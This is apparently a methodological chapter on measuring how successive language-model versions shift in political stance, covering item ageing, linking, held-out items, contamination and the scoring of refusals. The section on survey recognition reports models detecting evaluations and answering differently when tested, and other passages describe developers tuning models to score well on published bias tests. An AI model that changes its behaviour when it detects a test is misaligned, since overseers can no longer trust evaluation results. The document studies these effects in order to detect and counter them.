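### When general questions and concrete votes disagree

Even a well-documented questionnaire mostly records what a model says about general positions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares such answers with votes on actual laws. The first part of the study compared 66 models' answers to the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. In the second part, nine leading models used the official voter information to vote yes or no on 48 national referenda held between March 2021 and March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer 98 percent of the questions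 in the main test, which left eight models.

For each model, Barmettler correlated the parties' left-right positions with how often the model agreed with them. A negative correlation means more agreement with the left. The average was −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda, although none of the eight referendum correlations was individually significant. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on Smartvote, but 22 points less on the referenda. A model's position on Smartvote did not predict how it voted on the referenda, but eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

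Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large account for part of the pattern. Grok voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral on eight. Grok rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, so it seems to have rejected change of any kind. Rejecting everything can look like a political position if the proposals are unbalanced. Barmettler classed 23 as progressive and 17 as conservative, so a model that rejected all 40 would take the conservative side 23 times and the progressive side 17 times, and would appear slightly right-leaning.

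Smartvote and the referenda differ less in abstractness than the paper's title suggests, because Smartvote also asks about specific policies, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. The two also differ in the issues they cover and in their answer scales. Smartvote offers four answers instead of two, and Barmettler concedes that the study cannot fully separate the effect of the scale from a real difference in behaviour.

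Still, the results are a good reason to include both general principles and specific proposals in the bank and to report their averages separately. They also explain the third row of the childcare table. If every left-worded item proposes a change and every right-worded item defends current policy, a version that becomes more cautious will appear to have moved right.

### How items age

An item's meaning can change even if its wording doesn't. Pew Research Center (2012) included the statement "Gays and lesbians should be allowed to marry legally" in an online political quiz. At the time, agreeing meant supporting a change in the law across much of the United States. Since 2015, when same-sex marriage became legal nationwide, agreeing has meant supporting existing law. A model that tends to defend existing policy could switch from disagreeing to agreeing without any change in its attitude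 to gay rights.

Parties also change their positions. A proposal for import tariffs may come mainly from the left in one decade and from the right in another, and the scoring direction fixed at the start will then be out of date. Items also age when the sums of money they mention lose value, the politicians they name leave office, or terms that were once neutral become slogans.

Each version of a language model is trained on data up to a certain date. If a law passes between two versions' cutoff dates, the old version may respond to an item about it as if it were still a proposal, while the new one treats it as existing law, even when both are asked on the same day.

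The program should review the bank on a fixed schedule, such as once a year, and note for each item whether the relevant law, party positions or amounts have changed. If researchers edit an item's wording, they should give it a new identifier and count it as a new item, because Pew advises identical wording for any comparison over time. Smartvote can write a new questionnaire for each election because it matches voters with that year's candidates. A tracking program also needs continuity, so it has to replace some items and leave others unchanged.

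### Item response theory

Replacing items affects the average because some statements attract more right-wing answers than others. Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, separates the position of whoever is answering from the properties of the questions. For an item with two possible answers, a common version is

$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{\exp\big(a_i(\theta - d_i)\big)}{1 + \exp\big(a_i(\theta - d_i)\big)},$$

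where $P_i(\theta)$ is the probability that a model version with position $\theta$ gives the right-wing answer to item $i$. The value $d_i$ is the position at which that probability is one half, and $a_i$ shows how sharply the item separates versions on either side of that point. Here $\theta$ is on a scale set by the analysis, not the −2 to +2 stance scale.

A version at −0.5 gives the right-wing answer 18 percent of the time on an item with $a_i = 1.5$ and $d_i = 0.5$. If the researchers replace that item with one where $d_i = -0.5$ and $a_i$ is the same, the version gives the right-wing answer half the time, so its score rises even though its position hasn't changed. For items with four answer options, the graded response model applies a similar curve to each boundary between neighbouring options. *What Societies Are Polarized About* uses this model, along with items that the surveys share,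 to put surveys from many countries on common scales.

Wachter and colleagues apply item response theory to language models, with a separate first stage for refusals. They had six models answer each of 105 items 105 times, giving 630 answers per item, to satisfy a rule of thumb that the sample should be at least five times the number of items. These answers show how consistent each model is, but because they come from only six distinct respondents, they reveal less about how the items behave than answers from 630 people would. The team had fine-tuned four of the six models to be liberal or conservative, which helps to widen the range of stances but may not reflect how ordinary versions differ.

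A tracking program with a few dozen versions will have a milder form of the same problem and less need for the full method. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren, adopted item response theory in the 1980s partly because each pupil had less than an hour and could answer only some of the questions (Beaton, Rogers and colleagues, 2011, *From The NAEP Primer*). A language model can answer every item in every wave, so simple averages over shared items are a sensible main result, with item response theory used to check for items with unusual response patterns.

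### Items that move more than the rest

The most useful of these checks looks for differential item functioning, where two groups with the same general position answer an item differently. In version tracking, this means that a model's answers to an item change more than the shift in its general position would predict. Suppose a version at −0.4 replaces the one at −0.5 in the earlier example. On the original item, the share of right-wing answers should rise from 18 to about 21 percent. If it rises to 60 percent, most of the increase is specific to that item.

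A simpler check uses stance scores. For each item, researchers subtract the average shift on all the other shared items from that item's shift. If an item moves by +0.90 while the rest move by +0.05 on average, the excess is 0.85.

The cause could be a new law, a change in how the model reads a phrase, or the item appearing in its training data. The model's stance on that one issue may also have changed, for example because the developer wrote new guidance on it. Researchers should read the raw answers and look at related items before deciding what to do. If all six childcare items have moved by a similar amount, the program has probably found a real change, and deleting them would hide it. If only one has moved and a law has just made it obsolete, the program should retire it.

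The method measures each item against the others, so if most of the items age in the same direction at once, they will look normal and the few sound ones will look odd. Only a review of the items' content can catch this problem.

### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP is the classic case of a change in a test that looked like a change in the people taking it. Its reading scores were much lower in 1986 than in 1984 for 9- and 17-year-olds, but slightly higher for 13-year-olds. Officials suspected an error. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that other reading tests showed no similar decline, and that NAEP's director thought everyone would have noticed a real drop of that size. NAEP held back its report on reading trends while it looked for an explanation.

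Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They suspected changes in the assessment itself but lacked the data to estimate their effect. A panel of experts also blamed the changes, as Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*. The 1986 test took place 22 days earlier in the year and included more background questions. One panel member, the Harvard reading specialist Jeanne Chall, argued instead that the declines in reading scores were real and might partly reflect a move away from phonics.

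To check the apparent drop in reading scores between 1984 and 1986, NAEP gave both years' tests to students in 1988. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) published the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*. Rothman (1990) reports in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that the new analysis found only a slight decline between 1984 and 1986, at all three ages, and a recovery by 1988. The rest of the apparent drop probably came from asking the 1984 questions in a different context, although the report called the results "not fully understood". It advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

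Repeating the old questions was not enough to protect NAEP, because the context around them had changed. In a model survey, starting a new conversation for each item keeps earlier questions from influencing the answer, but the instructions, answer options and length limit are also part of an item's context. They have to stay the same for any item that connects one wave with the next. NAEP later ran a separate long-term trend test alongside its main one, and the National Assessment Governing Board notes that the two trend lines do not quite match where they overlap.

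### Linking an old form to a new one

An anchor item is one that researchers keep unchanged so that they can put the results of different surveys on one scale. Suppose that version A answers a form of 100 items and scores −0.40. The researchers then retire 20 items and add 20 new ones, and version B scores −0.10 on the new form. The apparent shift is +0.30. The 80 anchors give a different result:

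| Items | Version A | Version B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole form (100 items) | −0.40 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Anchors (80 items) | −0.35 | −0.30 | +0.05 |
| Retired items (20) | −0.60 | not asked | |
| New items (20) | not asked | +0.70 | |

The last two rows can be calculated from the first two. For example, the calculation for version A is (100 × −0.40 − 80 × −0.35)/20 = −0.60. The anchors make up 80 percent of the form, so they contribute 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 to the apparent shift. The other 0.26 comes from comparing 20 old items with 20 different ones, so it isn't clear evidence of a change in the model.

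The simplest way to link the forms is to add the anchor shift to version A's original score, which puts version B at −0.40 + 0.05 = −0.35 on the old scale. This assumes that version B's answers to the retired items would have shifted by the same amount as its answers to the anchors. The assumption is more plausible if the anchors cover all the topics, contain equal numbers of left-worded and right-worded statements, and include both principles and proposals. If the 20 replaced items were all about migration, the anchor shift would be weak evidence of how answers to those items would have shifted.

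If version A is still available, researchers can test the assumption by giving it the new items as well. If it scores +0.65 on them, the new items attract more right-wing answers. Version A's total on the new form is then 0.8 × −0.35 + 0.2 × 0.65 = −0.15, and the shift to version B is again +0.05. If version A instead scores −0.60 on the new items, version B answers them very differently, a difference the anchors did not show. Once the provider withdraws version A, researchers can't tell these two cases apart, so they should have replacement items ready before they need them.

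The 1990 NAEP report also recommended using new items to measure long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments. A tracking program can follow the same rule by running new items alongside the old ones for two waves before counting the new ones towards the score. Each replacement should match the retired item's topic, direction and type, because swapping a general principle for a concrete proposal could cause the kind of shift that Barmettler found.

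Small errors in linking add up. If a program replaces 20 of a form's 100 original items each year, none will remain after the fifth year, and any comparison with the first wave will depend on a chain of five links. It is safer to keep a core of durable items, such as general statements about taxes or punishment, for as long as possible. The program can also keep asking the retired items in a separate series. With 20 items, 20 runs and five models, this adds only 2,000 answers per wave and lets researchers check later whether they were right to retire the items.

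## Held-out items and training contamination

Keeping items unchanged for years makes survey waves comparable, but it also gives those items, or material derived from them, more time to end up in training data. This contamination may lead a new version to answer the items differently while its answers to other questions on the same topics stay the same. A tracking program can detect some contamination by keeping part of its item bank unpublished. If answers to the published items change between two versions and answers to the unpublished ones don't, the change is probably narrower than scores on the published items suggest.

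### How published items reach a model

The simplest way for survey items to enter a model's training data is through pretraining. Developers collect text from the web, where a well-known questionnaire appears many times, in copies of the test, scoring guides, and articles about how earlier chatbots answered it.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for contamination using four questionnaires on personality, values and morality. They hid the most informative word in each item, and the models restored it 39 percent of the time on average, with GPT-5 reaching 79 percent. The models did worse at reciting an item from its number alone. On average, their attempts were no closer to the real wording than a short definition of the trait. But the models could usually identify which trait an item measured, and GPT-5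 could choose answers that came within about 0.1 points per item of a requested score.

Some of this may reflect reading comprehension rather than memory. A model that has never seen "I see myself as someone who is reserved" can work out that it concerns extraversion. Han and colleagues compared their results with guessing and similar baselines, but newly written items would have been a better test of memory. They also left out political questionnaires and did not measure whether familiarity changed the models' normal answers. Still, a model that can produce any score on request could also learn to produce the score its developer wants.

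Hiding the scoring key offers little protection. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructs the Political Compass's scoring from 372 sets of random answers submitted to the test's website. Switching from one extreme answer to the other moves the score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic item and 0.47 for a social one, so anyone who wanted a more central score would know which items to work on first.

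Developers can also raise a model's score by training on items similar to the test's, without using any of the originals. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new prompt pairs from the 60 categories and nine task types in Anthropic's public test of political bias. The aim was to make a model more even-handed, and the paper used Anthropic's method to measure whether this had worked.

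A third route requires no training on the items. A developer that publishes its own political-bias results, as OpenAI has done, has a reason to care about them, and its staff can run the evaluation on several candidate versions and release the one with the best score.

### Training a model to be even-handed

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, show how much direct training can achieve. They made identical requests about 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and scored the answers for "sentiment consistency" and "helpfulness consistency". The first is high when a model frames both sides in a similar way, and the second is high when it gives a direct and substantial answer to both requests. A model needs to do well on both scores, because it could do well on the first by hedging about everything.

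The researchers then trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, with about 500 prompts for each goal. For the sentiment prompts, they generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. A judge model then gave the highest reward to new answers that were helpful and fell midway between the two. Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 percent and helpfulness consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 percent. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the leading models they tested, reached 47.4 and 87.6 percent.

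The trained model also improved from 82 to 98 percent on Anthropic's test, whose prompts differ substantially from the ones in training. This suggests that the model learned more than a set of stock answers. But both tests use paired requests from opposite sides, so the results are weaker evidence of how the model would answer a survey item. What the model learns to treat as balanced also depends on the sample answers, so lopsided samples will produce a lopsided model.

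Even-handedness is a reasonable goal for developers to train for. If a model becomes more even-handed across the whole survey, a tracking program should report the change. The survey results are misleading when the model is even-handed only on the questions that researchers are known to ask.

### When a model recognizes a survey

A model may also answer differently because it can tell it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The probability that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, because they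 asked the models directly. They did not test whether noticing a test changes behaviour.

Evidence on that point is mixed. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify it as a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. When the researchers raised the batch size from one question to 20, GPT-4's answers shifted towards desirable traits, such as being agreeable, by an average of 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, which is a very large effect. Paraphrasing the items did not remove the shift, so memorized wording was probably not the cause.

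Those models date from 2023 or early 2024. Li and colleagues cite more recent experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour.

By contrast, *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap (a difference in behavior when observed) of more than 1 percent. It also cites evidence that models that remark on being tested mostly behave as they would have anyway. Evaluators still take the problem seriously. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

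Held-out items do not solve this problem, because an agree–disagree statement with four answer options looks like a survey question even if it is unpublished. Asking one item per conversation and leaving words such as "survey" and "test" out of the instructions should both help. Researchers can also rewrite a few items as ordinary user requests and check whether the answers show the same shift.

### What contamination looks like without a right answer

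On a math test, contamination raises the score because the model has seen the correct answers. An opinion item has no correct answer to memorize, so contamination can shift the score in either direction or make the model stop taking positions.

Neutrality that appears only on well-known items can be a sign of contamination. Suppose a new version responds to a published childcare statement with the same polished summary of both sides in all 20 runs, but readily takes a side on an unpublished statement about the same policy. Its developer has probably prepared it for the published statement or very similar ones. A model trained on the many web articles about left-leaning chatbots may also reproduce the answers those articles attribute to its predecessors.

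If a model gives one fixed answer to the published wording of an item but varied answers to a paraphrase, it may have learned the wording. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) gave models the same questionnaire twice, with instructions to answer honestly and then to make a good impression, and measured the difference. A political version could instruct the model to appear as neutral as possible. If the model's normal answers match these "neutral" answers on published items but not on unpublished ones, that would suggest it has learned neutral-looking answers to the published items.

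A shift on famous items alone is weak evidence of training contamination. Kamal and colleagues found that even training on politically neutral text moved Political Compass scores. To learn whether publication caused the shift, researchers need a comparable set of unpublished items.

### Dividing one pool at random

The comparison works best if the researchers write all the items first and let chance decide which ones to publish. The childcare table in the previous section had six kinds of item, combining two directions with three types. For this design, they write two items of each kind. A pair of right-worded general principles might be:

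- Parents should pay for childcare themselves.
- Families should bear the cost of childcare, not taxpayers.

A coin toss decides which item in each pair goes into the public set and which goes into the held-out set. With 17 topics and six pairs per topic, each set has 102 items and the same mix of topics, directions and types. Asking five models all 204 items 20 times each produces 20,400 answers per wave.

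Without the coin toss, the researchers might publish the clearest items and hold back the awkward ones, or keep the most revealing items for themselves. If the public set contained more items on which models' answers change easily, a real change of stance would show up more in that set and look like contamination. Random assignment leaves only chance differences between the sets, which the margin of error can account for. The researchers should toss the coins before they see any model's answers.

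The Political Compass cannot serve as the public set because its items were not assigned to that set at random. They became famous for reasons that may also affect how models answer them. The random design measures the effect of publishing this program's own items, which will probably be smaller than the effect of two decades of fame.

Researchers should run the first wave before they publish the public set, so that both sets have a baseline from versions that could not have trained on them. Later versions whose training data ends before the publication date provide another check. If they already show a gap between the two sets, publication cannot be the reason.

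Held-out items need an expiry date because each wave exposes them to more people and systems. One workable schedule is to retire two pairs per topic each year, so that each pair is used for three years. The program then publishes the retired held-out items and adds 34 new pairs, asking each pair once before publishing its public half. This changes both the public and held-out sets, so scores must be linked across the change, as with any other replaced items.

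### Why secrecy weakens after the first wave

To survey a closed model, researchers have to send the items to the company that owns it. The company may store them, and its staff may read them. A contract may rule out training on API data, but outsiders can't check whether the company keeps to it. An account that sends 20 identical requests for each of 204 political statements is also easy to spot in a log. After the first wave, the developer may therefore have seen the "held-out" items, even if they remain unpublished.

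Researchers can limit the exposure of held-out items by running open-weight models on their own computers, so that no company receives the items. They should also run the judge model themselves, because a company hosting it would receive every item along with the answers. Consumer apps may have looser rules on training than APIs do, so a survey of an app should use public items or ones due for retirement.

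The cleanest comparison uses a reserve of items that the researchers have never sent to anyone. When a new version comes out and the old one is still available, they test both on the reserve items in an overlap wave. Both versions finished training before the researchers sent out the items, so neither can have learned them. Each item can be used this way only once per developer, so it may be best to save the reserve for cases where the regular sets give conflicting results.

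### Letting outsiders check hidden items

When items are secret, other researchers can't judge whether the wording is fair or repeat the survey, and the people running it could quietly drop items that gave inconvenient answers. Three remedies help with different parts of this problem.

A hashed commitment proves that the items haven't changed. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code, and changing even one comma produces a completely different code. The program publishes the code for its held-out list before the first wave. When it later releases the list, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. The program should add a long random string to the list before hashing it, or someone could guess the items and test each guess against the code. It should also register a single commitment for each list, since a program that committed to ten lists could reveal only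 the one it liked.

Outsiders can't judge the quality of the items from the hash. They have to wait until the program publishes the retired items with all the raw answers, when they can criticize the wording and rescore the answers. By then, the developer may have withdrawn the versions tested, so only open-weight models are certain to be available for rerunning the full survey.

A trusted third party, such as a university or statistical agency, can check the survey sooner. It could hold a copy of the items, review them for balance and run part of the wave itself. Each additional holder could leak the items, so one or two are probably enough. Meanwhile, the program can publish the score, topic and direction of every held-out item without its wording. A developer could still use a detailed list of topics and item types to generate thousands of similar questions, as *Evaluation-Conditioned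 Training* did with Anthropic's categories.

### Comparing the two changes

The program estimates the effect of publication by subtracting the change on held-out items from the change on public ones:

$$G = (P_{\text{new}} - P_{\text{old}}) - (H_{\text{new}} - H_{\text{old}}),$$

where $P$ is the average score on public items and $H$ the average on held-out items. Economists call this a difference in differences. A real change of stance should move both sets and cancel out, and so should a change in how the model reacts to surveys in general.

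Here is an invented example, with standard errors as a measure of the uncertainty in each change:

| Items | Old version | New version | Change | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.30 | 0.06 |
| Held-out | −0.60 | −0.55 | +0.05 | 0.08 |
| Gap | | | +0.25 | 0.10 |

If the errors in the two sets are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(0.06² + 0.08²) = 0.10. The gap is 2.5 times its standard error, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.45. The public items almost certainly moved further to the right than the held-out ones. A headline that the new version moved 0.30 to the right would therefore be misleading.

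Reporting that the model's stance hadn't changed would also be wrong, because the interval for the held-out change runs from about −0.11 to +0.21, which includes both zero and a noticeable move to the right.

The gap also doesn't prove that the developer trained on the items. The new version may have started to decline some of the public items, leaving an average based on different questions. A new law may have affected two or three items that happened to be public. A gap is also more likely to appear by chance if the program makes many comparisons. Among 20 pairs of versions with no contamination, about one will show a gap of two standard errors or more. The researchers should compare the engagement rates in the two sets, check whether a few item pairs account for most of the gap and, if the old version is still available, use the sealed reserve.

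### Does a trained stance spread to unseen items?

Held-out items are useful only if a real change of stance affects questions that the model hasn't seen. Two studies tested whether this happens by training models on one topic and asking them about others.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained four small Llama and Qwen models on right-leaning answers about one of six topics: crime, the economy, gender, immigration, race or science. They then asked 100 questions on each topic and had GPT-4o-mini label every answer as left (−1) or right (+1). To measure the spread from the trained topic $j$, they took the root mean square of the shifts on the other five:

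$$R_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \ne j}\left(s_i^{\text{trained}} - s_i^{\text{original}}\right)^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the average score on topic $i$. For Llama-3.1-8B, $R_j$ ranged from 0.50 after training on gender to 0.85 after training on crime. These are large shifts on a scale only two points long. They may overstate what a survey would find, because the prompt printed in the paper asks for an answer "reflecting a leaning perspective", which could encourage a model to take sides.

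The researchers traced much of the spread to a small group of neurons, the units inside the network, that responded to training on all six topics. Freezing these neurons during training reduced the spread, but most of it remained. The paper gives the average reduction as 20 percent, but for Llama-3.1-8B the average fell from about 0.63 to 0.42, a drop of 0.21 points, or a third.

The second study used a much larger model and milder training texts. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained three copies of GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, one with right-leaning answers, one with left-leaning answers and one with balanced answers. All the answers were in dry academic prose that avoided parties and politicians. They then tested the models on ten other subjects, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste, and a judge model scored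 each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left).

The right-trained model moved by −0.186 and the left-trained one by +0.168, averaged over the ten subjects absent from training. On new questions about economics, the trained subject, the shifts were −0.26 and +0.24, so the untrained subjects moved about 70 percent as far. Three other judge models, two of them from other companies, gave very similar results. The change also appeared on a German voting advice questionnaire, where the right-trained model's agreement with the pro-business FDP rose from 49 to 63 percent. Training GPT-4.1 on only 50 answers about workplace policy, in the style of a diversity-minded consultant, moved it to the left by 0.152. A developer could therefore change a model's political answers without training it on politics.

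The direction of the training texts did not fully determine the result. On the Political Compass's economic scale, training on balanced answers moved the model slightly further right than right-leaning training did. The original model scored −8.38, the right-trained one −4.00 and the balanced one −3.50. Google's smaller Gemma 3 showed the same pattern on the ten subjects, with weaker shifts overall of −0.04 after right-leaning training, +0.09 after left-leaning and −0.06 after balanced.

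The effect also weakened when Graham and colleagues mixed the economics answers with an equal number of everyday ones. The left-trained GPT-4.1 kept about half its shift, and the right-trained one still differed significantly from the original in only two of the ten subjects. Commercial post-training mixes many more kinds of data, so the effect of a small set of political examples may spread less there than in these experiments.

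Together, the two studies support the use of held-out items. If a stance can spread from economics to criminal justice, a real change on childcare should reach an unpublished question about childcare. But the same spread can hide contamination. Let $S$ be the real change of stance, $C$ the extra shift that training on the public items causes in those items, and $r$ the share of that extra shift that spreads to the held-out ones. Then

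$$\Delta P = S + C, \qquad \Delta H = S + rC, \qquad G = (1-r)\,C,$$

where $\Delta P$ and $\Delta H$ are the changes on public and held-out items. In the worked example, if nothing spreads ($r = 0$), the extra shift is 0.25 and the real change is +0.05. If half of it spreads, the extra shift is 0.50 and the real change is −0.20, a move to the left. If all of it spreads, the gap disappears. By then the training has changed the model's answers well beyond the published items, and users will probably notice the difference too.

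A program can roughly estimate $r$ by contaminating a model on purpose. Researchers train a copy of an open-weight model on ordinary training data mixed with right-leaning answers to the public items, and survey it before and after. Because the only survey items they trained on were public, they can treat $S$ as zero. If the public items move by 0.80 and the held-out ones by 0.60, $r$ is 0.75 and the gap is only a quarter of the effect. $r$ will differ between models and training methods, so the researchers should try several. They should also do this on their own computers, since sending the held-out items to a company's training service would expose those items.

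## Refusals and answers that take no position

Comparing public items with held-out ones works only if the model answers both. When two versions decline different questions, the average score can change even if no stance has, or stay the same even if several stances have changed.

Suppose version A answers 100 items. It takes a left-wing position, scored −1, on 60 of them and a right-wing position, scored +1, on the other 40, so its mean is −0.20. Version B holds the same stances but refuses 30 of the 60 items on which A was left-wing. That leaves 30 answers at −1 and 40 at +1, so the mean moves from left to right, to +0.14, even though no stance has changed.

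Refusals can also hide a change. Version C answers +1 on 15 items where A answered −1, and it refuses 25 of the items where A gave a right-wing answer. This leaves C with 45 answers at −1 and 30 at +1, so its mean is −0.20, the same as A's. Yet on the 75 items that both versions answer, the mean rises from −0.60 for A to −0.20 for C.

Real refusals can be lopsided too. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), when asked to predict how favorably Americans viewed the 2024 presidential candidates, Claude 3 Haiku declined to give figures for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), models skipped more questions under some experimental conditions than others, with no clear pattern by model family.

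### Coding each response

Researchers have to recognize refusals before they can deal with them. Four codes cover most responses to a political item. The replies below are invented responses to the statement that childcare should be free for three days a week.

| Code | Example | Takes a position? | Stance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal | "I don't give opinions on political questions." | No | None |
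| Balanced discussion without a choice | "Supporters say it helps parents work. Critics point to the cost." | No | None |
| Position taken | "I'd support that, though it would be expensive." | Yes | −1 |
| Unreadable output | An empty reply, or one that breaks off before the point | Unknown | None |

Open refusals and balanced discussions both count as refusals, but they need separate codes. If a new version replaces curt refusals with long summaries of both sides, its engagement rate stays the same even though users get quite different answers.

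The hardest distinction is between a balanced discussion and a moderate position. Timoneda separates them by asking whether the model presents the view as its own. "I think both sides have real merit" is a position and scores 0 on the −2 to +2 scale. "I can't take sides, but here is what each side says" is a refusal and gets no score. A reply that states one side as fact also takes a position.

Some replies both decline and answer, for example by saying that an AI has no opinions and then calling free childcare a sound investment. *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) records abstention and attempted answers separately, so one reply can count as both. The distinction mattered for one of its five models, Qwen 3.5. When the researchers steered it towards abstaining, it abstained in 88 percent of its replies, but in 60 percent it also attempted an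 answer, nearly always by rejecting the question's premise. In a political survey, researchers should score any position such a reply takes and flag the disclaimer.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5 and DeepSeek sometimes refused by returning an error code instead of a sentence. A script that treats every error as a technical fault would count these refusals as unreadable output, or keep resending the request until it got an answer. Researchers can retry a technical fault up to a fixed number of times, but they should never retry a refusal, because that would select the runs in which the model was most willing to answer. They should leave unreadable outputs out of the engagement rate and report their number separately.

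### What each treatment assumes

Version B's 30 refusals leave a hole in the data, and there are several ways to deal with it:

| Treatment | B's mean | Change from A | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average whatever B answered | +0.14 | +0.34 | The refused items would have averaged the same as the answered ones |
| Compare only items both answered | +0.14 | 0.00 | None about the refused items, but the result covers only 70 items |
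| Score refusals as 0 | +0.10 | +0.30 | Taking no position is the same as taking a centrist one |
| Fill the gaps with A's answers | −0.20 | 0.00 | B's stances on the refused items have not changed |
| Allow any score from −2 to +2 | −0.50 to +0.70 | −0.30 to +0.90 | The scale has ends |

Comparing only the shared items gives the best main result, because A's mean on those 70 items is also +0.14 and the spurious shift disappears. But the shared items may leave out the most interesting questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares language models with respondents to the European Social Survey and drops items that at least one model refused completely. One dropped item asked respondents to place themselves on the left–right scale, and 14.9 percent of people skipped it, more than any other question.

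Scoring refusals as 0, the midpoint of the scale, is misleading in a measure of stance, because a version that refused all 100 items would get the same score as one that gave a centrist answer to every item. The midpoint is defensible if the aim is to describe the impression a chatbot gives, since someone who reads a summary of both sides may see the chatbot as neutral.

Refusals can also undo the balance between left-worded and right-worded statements. If a survey has 50 of each and a version refuses 20 of the left-worded ones, 62.5 percent of its answers are to right-worded statements and 37.5 percent are to left-worded ones. If the version's readiness to agree is 0.40, this imbalance adds 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10 to its average. Comparing shared items removes this effect only if the old version is equally ready to agree, so researchers should check how many statements of each type remain.

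### Worst-case bounds

The last row of the table uses worst-case bounds, a method with a long history in statistics. Horowitz and Manski (1995) point out that nonresponse usually makes it impossible to calculate a population average without untestable assumptions, but that researchers can still work out the range in which the average must lie. If $e$ is the engagement rate and $m$ the mean of the answered items, the mean over all items lies between

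$$e\,m - 2(1-e) \quad \text{and} \quad e\,m + 2(1-e).$$

For version B, $e$ is 0.70 and $e\,m$ is 0.10, so the bounds are 0.10 ± 0.60. Subtracting A's mean of −0.20 gives a change of between −0.30 and +0.90, so the stance could have moved in either direction.

The width of the range depends only on the number of refusals. With a refusal rate of 5 percent, the range would be just ±0.10 and worst-case bounds could settle many disputes, but at 30 percent they rarely settle any. B never used the ends of the scale in its 70 answers, so researchers could narrow the range by assuming that its answers to the refused items would also lie between −1 and +1. B's mean would then be between −0.20 and +0.40. But a model may well refuse the items on which it would have taken a more extreme position.

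### Lee bounds

Economists have a narrower alternative for cases where one group answers more often than the other. *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) studied Job Corps, an American job-training program. Wages are observed only for people who have jobs, and the training may affect who has one. Comparing wages directly would therefore compare different kinds of people, just as comparing B's 70 answers with A's 100 compares different sets of items.

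The method assumes that the change in who is visible goes in one direction only. Here this means that B answers nothing that A would have refused. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) uses the term "always-takers" for those who are visible either way, and in a model survey these are the items that both versions would answer. A's answers include them plus some extra ones. The share of extra answers is

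$$q = \frac{e_A - e_B}{e_A} = \frac{1.00 - 0.70}{1.00} = 0.30.$$

Nobody knows which 30 of A's answers are the extra ones, so the method calculates A's mean for both extremes. Removing the 30 most right-wing answers leaves 60 at −1 and 10 at +1, a mean of −0.71. Removing the 30 most left-wing answers leaves 30 at −1 and 40 at +1, a mean of +0.14. B's mean is +0.14, so the change on the always-answered items lies between 0 and +0.86. The true change, zero, is at the lower end of this range because B refused only left-wing items.

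Researchers who gave both versions the same 100 items don't need Lee bounds, since they can see which 70 items both answered. The bounds are useful when answers can't be paired, mainly with repeated runs, because run 7 of the old version has no particular connection to run 7 of the new one. In the childcare example from the first section, the old version took a position in all 20 runs and averaged −1.00, while the new one did so in 14 and averaged −0.50. Dropping the old version's six lowest answers gives a shift of +0.21, and dropping its six highest gives +0.79. Both bounds are positive, so extra refusals alone don't explain the gap, though with so few runs chance still might.

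If the assumption fails, the bounds can be wrong. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the true effect is zero and the assumption holds only roughly. The Lee bounds run from 0.02 to 1.46, so they miss the true value. In model surveys, a likely cause is that refusals move from one set of items to another. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) warns that a small model trained to imitate a larger one can shift its refusals this way while its overall refusal rate stays the same.

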